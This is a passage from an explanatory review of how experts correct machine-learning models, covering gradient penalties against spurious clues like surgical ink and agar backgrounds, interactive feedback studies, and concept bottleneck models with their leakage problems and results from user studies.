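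An expert may not need to mark many images. In a toy problem with coloured pixels, 50 marked examples (0.2% of the data) were enough to switch the network from one rule to another, as long as every training batch included some of them. Ross and colleagues also propose a version for experts who don't know the right reasons beforehand. It trains one network, automatically marks the inputs that network is most sensitive to, trains a second network with a penalty on those inputs, and so on. The expert then compares several networks that are accurate for different reasons and picks one. On the digits, one extra round was enough to stop the network relying on the squares without anyone marking them, though in some cases the last round brought that reliance back.

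### Erasing the ink

An expert's marks can also change the training data. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) presents CAIPI, a program that picks a case and shows the user the model's answer with an explanation. If the answer is wrong, the user gives the correct label. If the answer is right but the explanation highlights irrelevant parts of the case, the user marks them. For each marked part, CAIPI makes several copies of the case, replaces that part with random or alternative content, and keeps the label. It then retrains the model with the copies included.

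A model with two features is enough to compare the two methods. Let x₁ be +1 for a mole with an irregular border and −1 for a smooth one, and let x₂ be +1 if there is ink beside it and −1 if there isn't. The model computes the log-odds of melanoma as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the training photographs, every melanoma has an irregular border and ink, and every harmless mole has neither. Weights of 1 and 1 then fit the data exactly as well as weights of 2 and 0.

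| Mole | Risk with weights 1 and 1 | Risk with weights 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular border, ink (in the training data) | 88% | 88% |
| Smooth border, no ink (in the training data) | 12% | 12% |
| Irregular border, no ink | 50% | 88% |
| Smooth border, ink | 50% | 12% |

Ordinary training would settle on weights of 1 and 1, because the penalty on large parameters is lower for 1² + 1² than for 2² + 0². If the dermatologist marks ink as irrelevant, the middle sum penalizes the derivative for ink. With two classes, this derivative is w₂(1 − 2p), where p is the predicted risk. For weights of 1 and 1, it is about −0.76 for a melanoma, and its square adds 0.58 to the loss for each such image (before multiplying by λ₁). For weights of 2 and 0, the derivative is zero, so training shifts weight away from the ink.

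CAIPI would instead copy a photograph of a melanoma, erase the ink from the copy and keep the label. With weights of 1 and 1, the model gives this copy a risk of 50%, which adds 0.69 to the first sum of the loss. With weights of 2 and 0, the risk is 88% and adds only 0.13, so training on the copy also moves the model away from the ink.

The gradient penalty requires a model with usable derivatives, which rules out ordinary decision trees. CAIPI works with any model, but someone has to decide what to put in place of the marked part, which is simple for a grey square in a corner and much harder for a shadow on an X-ray.

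*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) compared the methods on small pictures of clothing with misleading patches in the corners. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy per training image and 85% with three. The gradient penalty also reached 85%. A program simulated the user and marked every misleading patch correctly.

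### Diseased leaves on agar

Schramowski and colleagues ran their main experiment on plant science data that accidentally contained a misleading clue. The team cut discs from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. They laid the discs on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed them on five consecutive days with a hyperspectral camera, which records many narrow bands of light, some invisible to the eye. This produced 2,410 images, 1,906 of them of infected leaves. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

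A network trained on these images reached a balanced accuracy of 99%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on healthy and infected leaves, so guessing gives 50%. A second network, trained on ordinary colour versions of the images, reached 89%. The team found 99% suspiciously high for such a difficult task, so they drew heat maps. These showed that, for infected samples, the hyperspectral network was using the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from the agar under healthy ones. The network could well have been useless in a farmer's field, where there is no agar.

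A plant physiologist looked at the heat maps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis. The team used this one decision to make a mask for each image that marked everything except leaf tissue as irrelevant. They then retrained both networks with a version of the penalty from Ross and colleagues. After retraining, the hyperspectral network's heat maps highlighted only the leaves, and for infected samples they often highlighted the spots.

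| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Colour, unchanged | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The corrected hyperspectral network scores lower than the original on the unchanged images, but those images still contain the agar clue, which gives an advantage to a network that uses it. The team had no images without the clue, so they overwrote the background in the existing ones. In the harsher of these two tests, the original network did no better than chance, while the corrected one still scored 82%.

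The corrected network's accuracy also fell when the background changed, from 95% to 87% or 82%. The network may still have been using the agar a little, or the artificial backgrounds may have caused errors because they were unlike anything in its training data. New photographs of leaves on a different surface would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

The correction failed on the colour images. The team tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 1,000, and none made the network ignore the background completely. An expert's correction can work only if the data contain valid signs of disease for the network to use instead. Schramowski and colleagues think the colour images contained too few, because the most useful signs on the leaf lie outside the visible range.

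Correcting a network that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph moved its heat maps off the tag, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The drop may have a similar cause, since the tag appeared only on horse photographs and ignoring it meant giving up an easy clue.

*Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) applies the idea to dermatology. It trains a network on dermatologists' feedback without first building an enlarged dataset as CAIPI does. Medical images can be harder to mark than images of leaves on agar, where the irrelevant part lies outside the relevant one. A surgeon's ink beside a mole is just as separate, but many errors involve areas that are harder to divide.

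### Why a better heat map may not mean better reasoning

A heat map marks a place in the image but not what the network has detected there. If a network mistakes a crust for an ulcer, the heat map will highlight the crust, which is where a dermatologist would look too, so she has nothing to mark as irrelevant. Models that predict named concepts, such as "ulcerated", make this kind of error visible.

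The penalty can also be zero while the network still uses the marked feature, because the penalty measures how the answer responds to a tiny change in the input. Suppose a network has an internal switch that is on only when more than half of a certain patch is inked. If the patch is 90% inked, slightly more or less ink changes nothing, so the derivative and the penalty are both zero. Yet wiping off all the ink would flip the diagnosis. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are only first-order approximations, which describe the network's behaviour close to a given input.

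In the leaf experiment, the team applied the penalty at the last convolutional layer, where each position combines information from a large area of the image. Some information about the agar could have reached positions that the heat map shows as leaf. The team also chose the penalty's strength by looking at the resulting heat maps, so it isn't surprising that they looked good. The tests with replaced backgrounds are much better evidence, because they measure whether the answers change when the clue is gone.

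Sometimes the explanation misses the problem. Ross and colleagues built a dataset in which each case combined measurements of a flower with measurements of a tumour, so that a network could use either to find the class. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test cases, which means the network had been relying on them. LIME is a popular tool that explains an answer by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour on altered copies of the input. Yet it identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement, so a cancer specialist shown that explanation would have had no reason to object. The gradients did reveal the flower measurements.

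Schramowski and colleagues say the approach assumes that both the model's explanations and the user's feedback are faithful. They note that even scientific experts do not always know the right reasons for a prediction. An expert can check a correction without either assumption by altering the marked feature in new cases and counting how many of the model's answers change.

### Fifty-six decisions about words

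The physiologist made one decision that applied to every image. With many interactive tools, the user instead makes a long series of small decisions, and the model retrains after each. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) tested whether such decisions improve a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative.

Twenty-five people with machine learning experience each received a model trained on 400 reviews, with about 6,460 words and phrases as features. Each participant saw 56 of the most informative words, one at a time, and decided whether the model should keep using each one. The screen showed examples of the word in use and the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on a development set of 100 reviews, with and without the word. The model retrained after each removal.

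By the end of the exercise, the average F1 score on the development set had risen from 0.767 to 0.807, so participants had good reason to think they were helping. But the average score fell on 2,500 reviews they had not seen, though the fall was not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues conclude that the exercise was "largely a waste of time" for this task.

With only 100 development reviews, a few lucky changes can raise the score by 0.04. A participant who keeps every change that raises it will overfit, collecting some that only suit those 100 reviews. But participants did not simply follow the score. They removed 28 words on average, and the score supported only about half of those removals. In a separate experiment with 100 crowd workers and invented scores, people's own sense of how positive or negative a word was influenced their decisions roughly three times as much as the score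 did. They presumably knew English well enough, but knowing what "life" means doesn't tell anyone whether a model with thousands of other features would work better without it.

Wu and colleagues then simulated such decisions with different datasets, algorithms and amounts of training data, and found no significant improvement on unseen reviews under any strategy. In a few cases the decisions helped, but only with models that were poor to begin with and stayed uncompetitive. The study covers only one kind of feedback (removing words) on one kind of task. Its main experiment used random forests, which are collections of decision trees, and involved no neural network or heat map. Wu and colleagues say they are not claiming that interactive machine learning fails. They recommend using people's knowledge for broader jobs, such as checking the quality of the training data and analysing errors.

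*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (2017) had already shown one way to avoid this problem. If a system has shown a user its training data, her feedback partly repeats those data, and the system can allow for this. In a study with 48 people, doing so reduced overfitting and improved predictions. *Orbit* (2024), a later tool for designing ranking systems, displays results for single examples next to totals for the whole dataset, so that users don't generalise from one case.

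*Talking Back* (2025) discusses a system that questions the expert when a new label seems to contradict an earlier one. If she has given two nearly identical cases different diagnoses, it shows her both and asks whether she is sure. The paper proposes letting her answer with a reason, for instance that one measurement is much larger in the first case, which the system would then have to use when it retrains. These questions could catch careless corrections, but not a mistake the expert makes consistently.

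### What giving feedback does to trust

An expert who spends her time correcting a system mostly sees its failures. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked 153 crowd workers to review 90 images from what they believed was an AI face detector. The researchers had drawn the face boxes by hand, with mistakes in 18 images. Some participants only judged whether the boxes in each image were right. Others also fixed the boxes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections. The detector's apparent accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds for a third of participants, stayed at 80% for another third, and fell for the rest.

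People who corrected the boxes rated the system as less accurate and trusted it less, even when they saw it improve. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and giving feedback accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it easier to remember. Lower trust could be useful where clinicians accept wrong suggestions too readily, but here it was unrelated to whether the system was getting better or worse.

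The participants in that study corrected the system's answers but not its explanations. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan later tested both kinds of correction in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026). They first extended the face experiment to 107 people, reusing some of the earlier data, to separate the effect of fixing boxes from the effect of believing that the system learns. Neither significantly affected trust or estimated accuracy, although people who fixed boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed. The paper's abstract reports that feedback lowered trust, but this experiment's test of trust does not support that.

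Two further experiments, with 144 crowd workers and 94 computing students, used a program that classified textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that contributed most. One group corrected the topic and another also corrected the list of words, supposedly for the system to use. A third group gave no such feedback. The groups did not differ significantly in trust or in how accurate they thought the program was. Honeycutt and colleagues think that choosing important words feels like sharing an opinion, whereas fixing a box feels like cleaning up a mistake. That explanation is plausible, but these experiments also differed from the earlier work in other ways, such as using text instead of images.

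In both text experiments, participants thought the program became more accurate from the first round to the last, but its accuracy stayed at 80% and it never learned from their corrections. An expert who thinks a network has improved since she corrected it may be making the same mistake.

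## How does correcting a model's intermediate concepts change its answer?

A concept bottleneck model, such as the dermatologist's, computes its answer only from the values of its named concepts. Those values can show that it has mistaken a crust for an ulcer, which a heat map can't. The prediction is f(g(x)), where x is the photograph, g predicts the concepts and f turns them into an answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks and tested what happens when someone corrects a concept.

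Suppose the dermatologist's model has three concepts and adds them up in log-odds. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Weight | Model's value | Contribution | With "ulcerated" at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Ulcerated | 1.5 | 0.9 | +1.35 | 0 |
| Bleeding | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Irregular border | 1.5 | 0.8 | +1.20 | +1.20 |
| Total | | | +0.85 | −0.50 |
| Risk of melanoma | | | 70% | 38% |

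The expert sees a score of 0.9 beside "ulcerated", recognises that the feature is a crust, not an ulcer, and changes the score to 0. The predicted risk falls from 70% to 38%. She can make this correction without knowing what the risk should be, because she only has to recognise an ulcer.

### Training the two parts

To build such a model, a developer needs training examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts and f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

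L_answer + λ · L_concepts

where the two losses measure errors in the answer and in the concepts. With a small λ, training favours accurate answers over accurate concepts.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" tested the independent, sequential and joint models on knee X-rays, using 36,369 examples. The task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts included bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Before any correction, the root mean square error was 0.418 grades for the sequential and joint models and 0.435 for the independent one, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy here. To simulate correction, a program replaced predicted concepts with their recorded true values. Replacing two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Replacing all ten gave the independent model the lowest error, presumably because the part of it that predicts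 the grade from the concepts had been trained on true values.

In one joint model, trained with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with their true values slightly increased the error, because the model's concepts no longer matched the real ones well.

The knee task also suits the method unusually well because the model's concepts are findings that radiologists use to assign the arthritis grade. Each correction therefore supplies part of what defines the grade, whereas dermatologists' concepts are only clues to melanoma. Koh and colleagues say it would take careful studies with people to show that working with the model benefits radiologists. A later section covers such studies.

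### Hidden information in a concept's value

The failure of the λ = 0.01 model is related to a wider problem called leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines it as a concept layer passing on information about the answer that the concept labels don't contain. Suppose "ulcerated" comes out at 0.4 for melanomas without ulcers and at 0.1 for harmless moles without ulcers. Both values mean "no", but f can use the difference to tell melanomas from harmless moles. If the dermatologist correctly marks both as not ulcerated, both values become 0 and f loses that information, so its answer may get worse.

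One test for leakage is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that a frog may get a truck's labels, and then retrain the model. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that its own model and one restricted to yes-or-no concepts scored at or near chance, while a popular "label-free" design, which needs no human concept labels, was almost as accurate as before.

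*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting a model's concepts can make its answers less accurate. The researchers generated pictures of two types of fictional robot and set the rule linking body parts to type, so they knew every true concept value. When another AI model had labelled the training concepts, a label-free model classified 71.9% of robots correctly without corrections, but only 53.6% after a program entered the true values for all the concepts the model was unsure of. The researchers then entered the model's own concept predictions, rounded to yes or no. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount even though no concept's meaning had changed, because the model had been using the decimals that rounding removed.

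Rounding every concept to yes or no from the start prevents concept values from leaking extra information, but it also gives the model less to work with. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such models start with accuracy well below that of its own models and improve slowly when only a few concepts are corrected. The paper instead penalizes surplus information in the concept values during training, and its models' accuracy rose steadily as a program corrected more groups of concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also uses a leakage penalty, in models that handle text as well as images.

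### Which concept to check first

A model may have dozens of concepts, and a doctor has time to check only a few. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several ways of choosing them. The simplest good one picks the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Another picks the concept that is likely to change the answer most:

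s = (1 − ĉ) · D(y₀, y) + ĉ · D(y₁, y)

Here ĉ is the predicted probability of the concept, y is the current answer, and y₀ and y₁ are the answers the model would give if the concept were absent or present. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

On a standard set of bird photographs, a program had to correct 43 concepts to halve the model's error when it chose them in random order, but only 12 when it started with the most uncertain ones. Correcting the most uncertain concepts first worked best on SkinCon, a set of skin images with concept labels, though its lead over random order was smaller.

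Neither rule would help the dermatologist much. For this mole, the uncertainty rule starts with "bleeding" (0.6) and the other rule starts with "irregular border". Both put "ulcerated" last because the model predicts it with 90% confidence. These rules direct an expert to the model's less confident predictions first, so she can miss a confident mistake if she stops early.

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose combinations of up to three concepts instead. They train a few short decision trees to imitate f, then rank the combinations for each case by how much their contributions differ between the possible answers. In one restaurant review, the original model predicted five stars instead of four because it gave too much weight to "customer expectations", which the review never mentioned. Only the tree method selected that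 concept for checking. On bird photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds, the tree model needed 7 corrected combinations to reach the accuracy that a linear model reached with 30. But the trees were about four percentage points less accurate before correction, and an expert may have to check three concepts for each combination.

The expert also needs a way to answer "I can't tell". Some researchers enter 0 when a feature isn't visible, which records a hidden black wing as not black. When Shin and colleagues did this to bird photographs on which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, the error rose to more than seven times its starting level.

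### Carrying a correction over to related concepts

In the melanoma example, the model may have predicted bleeding partly because ulcers often bleed. Correcting "ulcerated" leaves "bleeding" at 0.6 and the risk at 38%. If the dermatologist also corrects "bleeding", the risk falls to 25%, but she has to notice the second mistake herself.

*Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network that does this automatically. The network learns from the training data which concepts tend to occur together. After each correction, it updates the remaining concepts without changing the values the user entered. In the example, it might lower "bleeding" from 0.6 to 0.1, which would bring the risk to 27% after a single correction.

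On the bird photographs, the model reached its highest accuracy, 93.9%, after about 16 corrections with this network and about 24 without it. On a set of animal photographs, it reached 98% after 12 corrections with the network and 19 without it. The network can be added to a finished model, so this improvement takes little extra work.

Letting one correction change other concepts can also introduce errors. A mole can bleed without being ulcerated, but a network that has learned to associate the two may remove a correct "bleeding" label when the dermatologist removes the "ulcerated" label. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this risk for all models that link their concepts in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*. In their tests, letting one correction affect the others helped on birds, where concepts are strongly correlated, but did worse than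 separate corrections on photographs of faces. An interface could reduce the risk by showing the expert which other values changed.

### When the list leaves something out

Experts can correct only the concepts on the model's list. Shin and colleagues found that correcting every concept reduced the error to zero on the bird photographs but left it at about 29% on SkinCon. With sequential or joint training on SkinCon, corrections raised the error, whichever concepts the program chose. Shin and colleagues suspect that the limited list and leakage are the causes.

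The robots allow a cleaner test because Skirzyński and colleagues could leave out a concept on purpose. A robot's type depends partly on whether its feet are pointed or flat. The list they gave the model instead had the six foot shapes in its training pictures, while 40% of the test robots had other shapes. With every listed concept corrected, the model was right about 92% of the robots with familiar feet and 77% of the others. Its overall accuracy was still about two points below that of an ordinary network (88%), which can't be corrected. With the right list, the corrected model beat that network by about four points.

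Developers often respond to an incomplete list by passing f extra, unnamed information from the image. Skirzyński and colleagues tried three such designs, and none outperformed the ordinary network on the incomplete list, even with perfect corrections. In one design, the unnamed values contained the missing foot shape, but in a form that f had never learned to use.

Unnamed information can also interfere with corrections. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, point out that a correction changes the named concept but leaves the unnamed values as they were, which may give f a combination that was absent from its training data. They prove that the damage can be arbitrarily large however close a model comes to meeting two conditions that earlier work proposed as safeguards.

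### Two mistakes that cancel out

Correcting only some of the errors can be worse than correcting none. Suppose another mole is a melanoma with an irregular border and some bleeding but no ulcer. The model gives "ulcerated" 0.9, "bleeding" 0.6 and "irregular border" 0.1. With the same weights, it predicts a 45% risk of melanoma. The dermatologist correctly changes "ulcerated" to 0, and the predicted risk drops to 18%. Correcting all three concepts would have raised it to 55%.

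Verghese and colleagues propose a training penalty for such steps. If ℓ(S) is the loss after correcting the set of concepts S, and i is one more concept, the penalty is the average of

max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))

over randomly chosen sets and concepts. It is zero when the extra correction helps or makes no difference.

Researchers tested this on bird photographs by correcting 50 concepts in 512 random orders. In 91.2% of the orders, models trained only to do well once every concept was correct had a higher average loss at some point than with no corrections. Adding the penalty reduced this to 51.4%. These percentages count even minute increases in loss. The largest increase along the way averaged 0.0054, about the effect of lowering the probability given to the right species by half a percent of its value. The losses are averaged over many photographs, so predictions for a few birds could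 still have become much worse.

The remedy was less useful than it looked. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) repeated the bird experiment with 80 concept lists. The penalty reduced harm on all 80, but it also raised the loss on all 80, almost entirely because predictions were worse before any corrections. Harm is the increase in loss from that starting point, so a worse start makes harm look smaller.

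Lai and colleagues therefore report the harm H (the average increase in loss, counting zero where the loss fell) and the useful gain G (the average decrease, counted the same way) separately:

loss after correction = loss before + H − G

A model that ignores every correction has no harm and no gain, and would win any contest judged on harm alone.

The researchers applied this to breast ultrasound, where radiologists describe a lump's margin, orientation and other features in standard terms. Two readers with eight and nine years' experience labelled six such features without seeing the diagnosis, and a third with 16 years' experience settled disagreements. The researchers trained some models to do well on average over the possible corrections and others to do well in the worst case. In all 21 comparisons that started from the same uncorrected predictions, worst-case training reduced the harm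 from corrections but reduced their benefit by more. A hospital that chose the model with the least harm would therefore have got the less helpful one. The worst-case models' own uncorrected predictions, which these comparisons leave out, separated benign from malignant lumps slightly better.

Marcinkevičs and colleagues had earlier built a correctable model for ultrasound images in childhood appendicitis, one of the few other clinical systems that Lai and colleagues cite. Specialists provided the ultrasound labels, but a program still applied them.

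### Correcting the meaning of a concept for good

The corrections described so far each apply to only one case. If the model keeps mistaking crusts for ulcers, the dermatologist would rather correct what it counts as an ulcer than lower the weight of ulceration for every patient.

Colamonaco and colleagues designed a model that lets a user make corrections that carry over to later images. It divides an image into parts and compares each part with stored example pictures, called prototypes. Each prototype has its own list of concepts, and a part takes its concepts from the prototypes it most resembles. A user can look through the prototypes and their concepts. If a picture of a crust is wrongly labeled "ulcerated", she can change the label, and every later image that matches this picture will get the new one. She can also delete or add prototypes.

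To test this, the team deliberately put wrong concept labels into the training data for a task with pairs of coloured handwritten digits, so some prototypes showed one digit but were labelled as another. Relabelling the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy on clean test images from 92.8% to 97.8%. Deleting them raised it from 92.9% to 96.9%.

Mislabelled prototypes are easy to spot with handwritten digits, since anyone can see that a picture of a 3 isn't an 8. An edit to a skin model would work only if crusts and ulcers had separate prototypes. If they shared one blurry prototype, relabelling it would correct the model on crusts but introduce errors on ulcers. More prototypes would make separate ones more likely and tend to improve accuracy, but they also give the expert more to review. The design was also slightly less accurate than a standard concept bottleneck model on face photographs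 (83.0% versus 84.0%).

Where f is a simple weighted sum, an expert can also edit its weights, as with a GAM. Skirzyński and colleagues found that such an edit can raise accuracy before corrections but make corrections less useful, so checking only the first would miss the harm. Their model could only guess whether a robot had knees. Since both types of robot can have knees, an expert might reasonably prevent the model from counting them as evidence against one type. That rule set the weight on "has knees" to zero. Accuracy before corrections rose because the model no longer relied on a guess. But "has knees" was also the concept that most often needed correcting, and after the edit, correcting every concept raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8.

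### Adding concepts to an existing network

Most networks in use have no concept layer. When Koh and colleagues used simple linear models to read the concepts out of an ordinary knee X-ray network, the error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for a concept bottleneck model. Even with an accurate reading, a radiologist wouldn't know how to change the network's activations so that they represent no bone spur but are otherwise equivalent.

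A developer can instead leave the network as it is and train a concept layer on top. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this with CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They trained one concept layer for images and one for text, and the model picks the class whose text concepts best match the image's. A language model wrote the lists of concepts and an object detector labelled the images, so no expert had to do either. The loss in accuracy varied. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the model got 81.9% right, compared with 83.9% for a simple classifier on top of CLIP. On images of birds, it got 75.0% right, compared with 84.5%.

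The team then simulated corrections by raising the value of every concept that the labels marked as present.

| | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy after | 87.1% | 83.2% |
| Share of wrong answers corrected | 41.1% | 60.7% |
| Share of right answers spoiled | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| Accuracy after raising shuffled concepts | 81.1% | 53.5% |

The last row is a control in which the program raised the same number of concepts per image, but the wrong ones. Accuracy fell slightly on ImageNet and collapsed on birds, so the improvement depended on which concepts the program raised. On birds, raising the right concepts corrected about 830 wrong answers but spoiled about 440 right ones, and stronger edits did more damage.

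The control doesn't establish where the gain came from. When Shi and colleagues labelled the training images, they asked the detector only about concepts on the list for each image's true class. If they labelled the test images this way too, the "corrections" contained a strong hint about the answer that an expert looking at an unfamiliar case wouldn't have.

In another example, the model misclassified a picture as a barbershop because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the picture had no such sign. Setting that concept to zero in the model's description of a barbershop corrected the answer. Keeping this edit would also stop the model from using the sign as good evidence in pictures of barbershops that do have one.

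### Recorded labels in place of an expert

Nearly all the gains in this section come from simulated corrections, in which a program looked up the right value and entered it instantly and without error. Shen and colleagues had three doctoral students label concepts for a small set of misclassified texts, but the students specialized in statistics and computer science and were not using the model to make decisions.

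The field also relies heavily on one set of bird photographs. Skirzyński and colleagues counted 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020, and 72 of them used it. Many researchers, including Koh and colleagues, clean up its noisy labels by majority vote, so if most black terns have black underparts, every black tern gets that label. A "correction" then describes the species rather than the bird in the picture, and enough corrections nearly identify the species. Shin and colleagues show that for a black tern with white underparts, entering the true colour can lead the model to predict the wrong species, so a birdwatcher's accurate correction could make its answer worse.

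Real experts also make mistakes, so Skirzyński and colleagues simulated one who is right about 80% of the time on each concept. They compared this expert with perfect corrections and with a language model that was given the picture and was also right about 80% of the time. The table shows how many robots the standard model classified correctly, using the right list of concepts.

| Source of the corrections | None | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All uncertain concepts |
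|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The simulated expert helped most when it checked only one concept. Each further check was probably more likely to replace a value the model already had right. Such mistakes do more harm in models that respond strongly to corrections. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that the models that gained more from right corrections also lost more from wrong ones.

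The language model was about as accurate as the simulated expert overall, but its mistakes were concentrated on the robots' knees. It did no better than guessing on this concept, which needed correcting most often. When the researchers swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, the language model's corrections produced the larger gains instead of the expert's.

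## Do experts decide better when they can correct concepts as well as answers?

Simulated corrections don't involve a real expert, who may misjudge a concept, ignore the controls or already know the diagnosis. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology used a concept bottleneck model. Each diagnosed ten photographs of either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model displayed its diagnosis and its values for concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider. When a clinician moved a slider, the model recomputed its diagnosis, which she could follow or ignore.

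The model diagnosed 88% of its test images correctly, but only seven of the ten shown to the clinicians. Seven clinicians made 93 slider changes between them, and the other five made none. Those who made changes got 55 of 70 diagnoses right (78.6%), compared with 39 of 50 (78.0%) for those who made none (p = 0.46). One more correct diagnosis in the group that made none would have reversed the order. A study this small could easily miss a real benefit or harm.

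### Agreement with the model's first answer

The clinicians moved sliders on about 32 of the 120 photographs they diagnosed. On those, their diagnosis matched the model's first answer 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% on the rest. Furby and colleagues think using the sliders helped clinicians calibrate their trust, because 65.6% is closer to the model's actual accuracy of 70%. They think clinicians trusted the model too much when they left the sliders alone.

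But the clinicians chose when to use the sliders. A dermatologist who sees "melanoma" beside a lesion she considers harmless has a reason to look at the concepts, while one who agrees with the model can move on. Agreement with the model would then be lower on the photographs with slider changes even if the sliders didn't affect anyone's judgement. The statistical evidence is also weak. The p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction only, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.06. The published margins of error treat all 120 diagnoses as independent, although they came from 12 people.

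An expert can agree with a model as often as it is right and still trust it on the wrong cases. Suppose a model answers seven of ten yes-or-no questions correctly, and a clinician agrees with seven of its answers. If she accepts the seven correct answers and rejects the three wrong ones, she scores 100%. If she accepts all three wrong answers and only four of the correct ones, she scores 40%.

Furby and colleagues also report that agreement rose by almost 13 percentage points after clinicians moved the sliders. They counted a match with any answer the model gave at any point, so a clinician was certain to match if the model switched between the two diagnoses. Agreement with the model's final answer was 65.6%, the same as with its first.

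### Better concepts without better diagnoses

The clinicians' changes mostly maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept values. The model's diagnoses did not improve correspondingly, and they tended to get worse as clinicians made more changes to a case. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis.

Furby and colleagues suggest that the model and the clinicians relied on different concepts. The concept list may also be inadequate, as Shin and colleagues suspected of the list in SkinCon, the collection these photographs came from. Many of the changes were probably not meant as corrections. Furby and colleagues classify 48 as error corrections, in which a clinician moved a slider once, to nearly 0 or 1. The other 45 looked more like tests of how the model would respond.

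Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing where the model had found each concept. They made only 11 of the 93 changes and were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the others (p = 0.09). Every clinician had sliders and saw the model's answer, so the study can't separate the effect of correcting concepts from the effect of just seeing them, or show how well the clinicians would have done alone.

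### Blackjack with a faulty adviser

Furby and colleagues ran a larger study in which 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack. In all but the first game, a model recommended a move. Some players saw only the recommendation, while others also saw concepts such as the total value of their cards, with or without sliders. Half the players had a model that chose the best move 98.9% of the time, and the other half had one that misread certain cards and was right 81.3% of the time.

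Of the 52 players with sliders, 23 used them, making 243 changes. Players who saw the concepts without sliders made better moves than players who saw only the recommendation (p = 0.042, one-tailed). Players who used sliders to change concepts did not do significantly better than players who left their sliders alone (p = 0.195) or players who had no sliders (p = 0.27).

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this last effect. Its table lists an accuracy of 83.3% for people who changed concepts and 84.7% for those who didn't, but its text describes a trend in favour of making changes. The table's labels are probably swapped, because all four subgroups of people who made changes averaged at least 83.4%. Either way, the difference is small and not statistically significant.

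Players' changes improved the faulty model's recommendations or left them equally good, but tended to make the accurate model's worse. The changes also increased players' agreement with the model. On turns where they made changes, players agreed with its first recommendation 77% of the time and its final one 83% of the time. Furby and colleagues suspect that unsure players followed the model, whereas the clinicians treated it as a second opinion.

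### Emails and sparrows

The best comparison so far of correcting concepts with overriding answers is *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026). It analysed the decisions of 705 members of the British public rather than clinicians. In one study, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they identified which of two species a sparrow belonged to, using concepts such as "striped chest". Everyone judged ten items, and for those who had a model's help, the model was right about eight of them.

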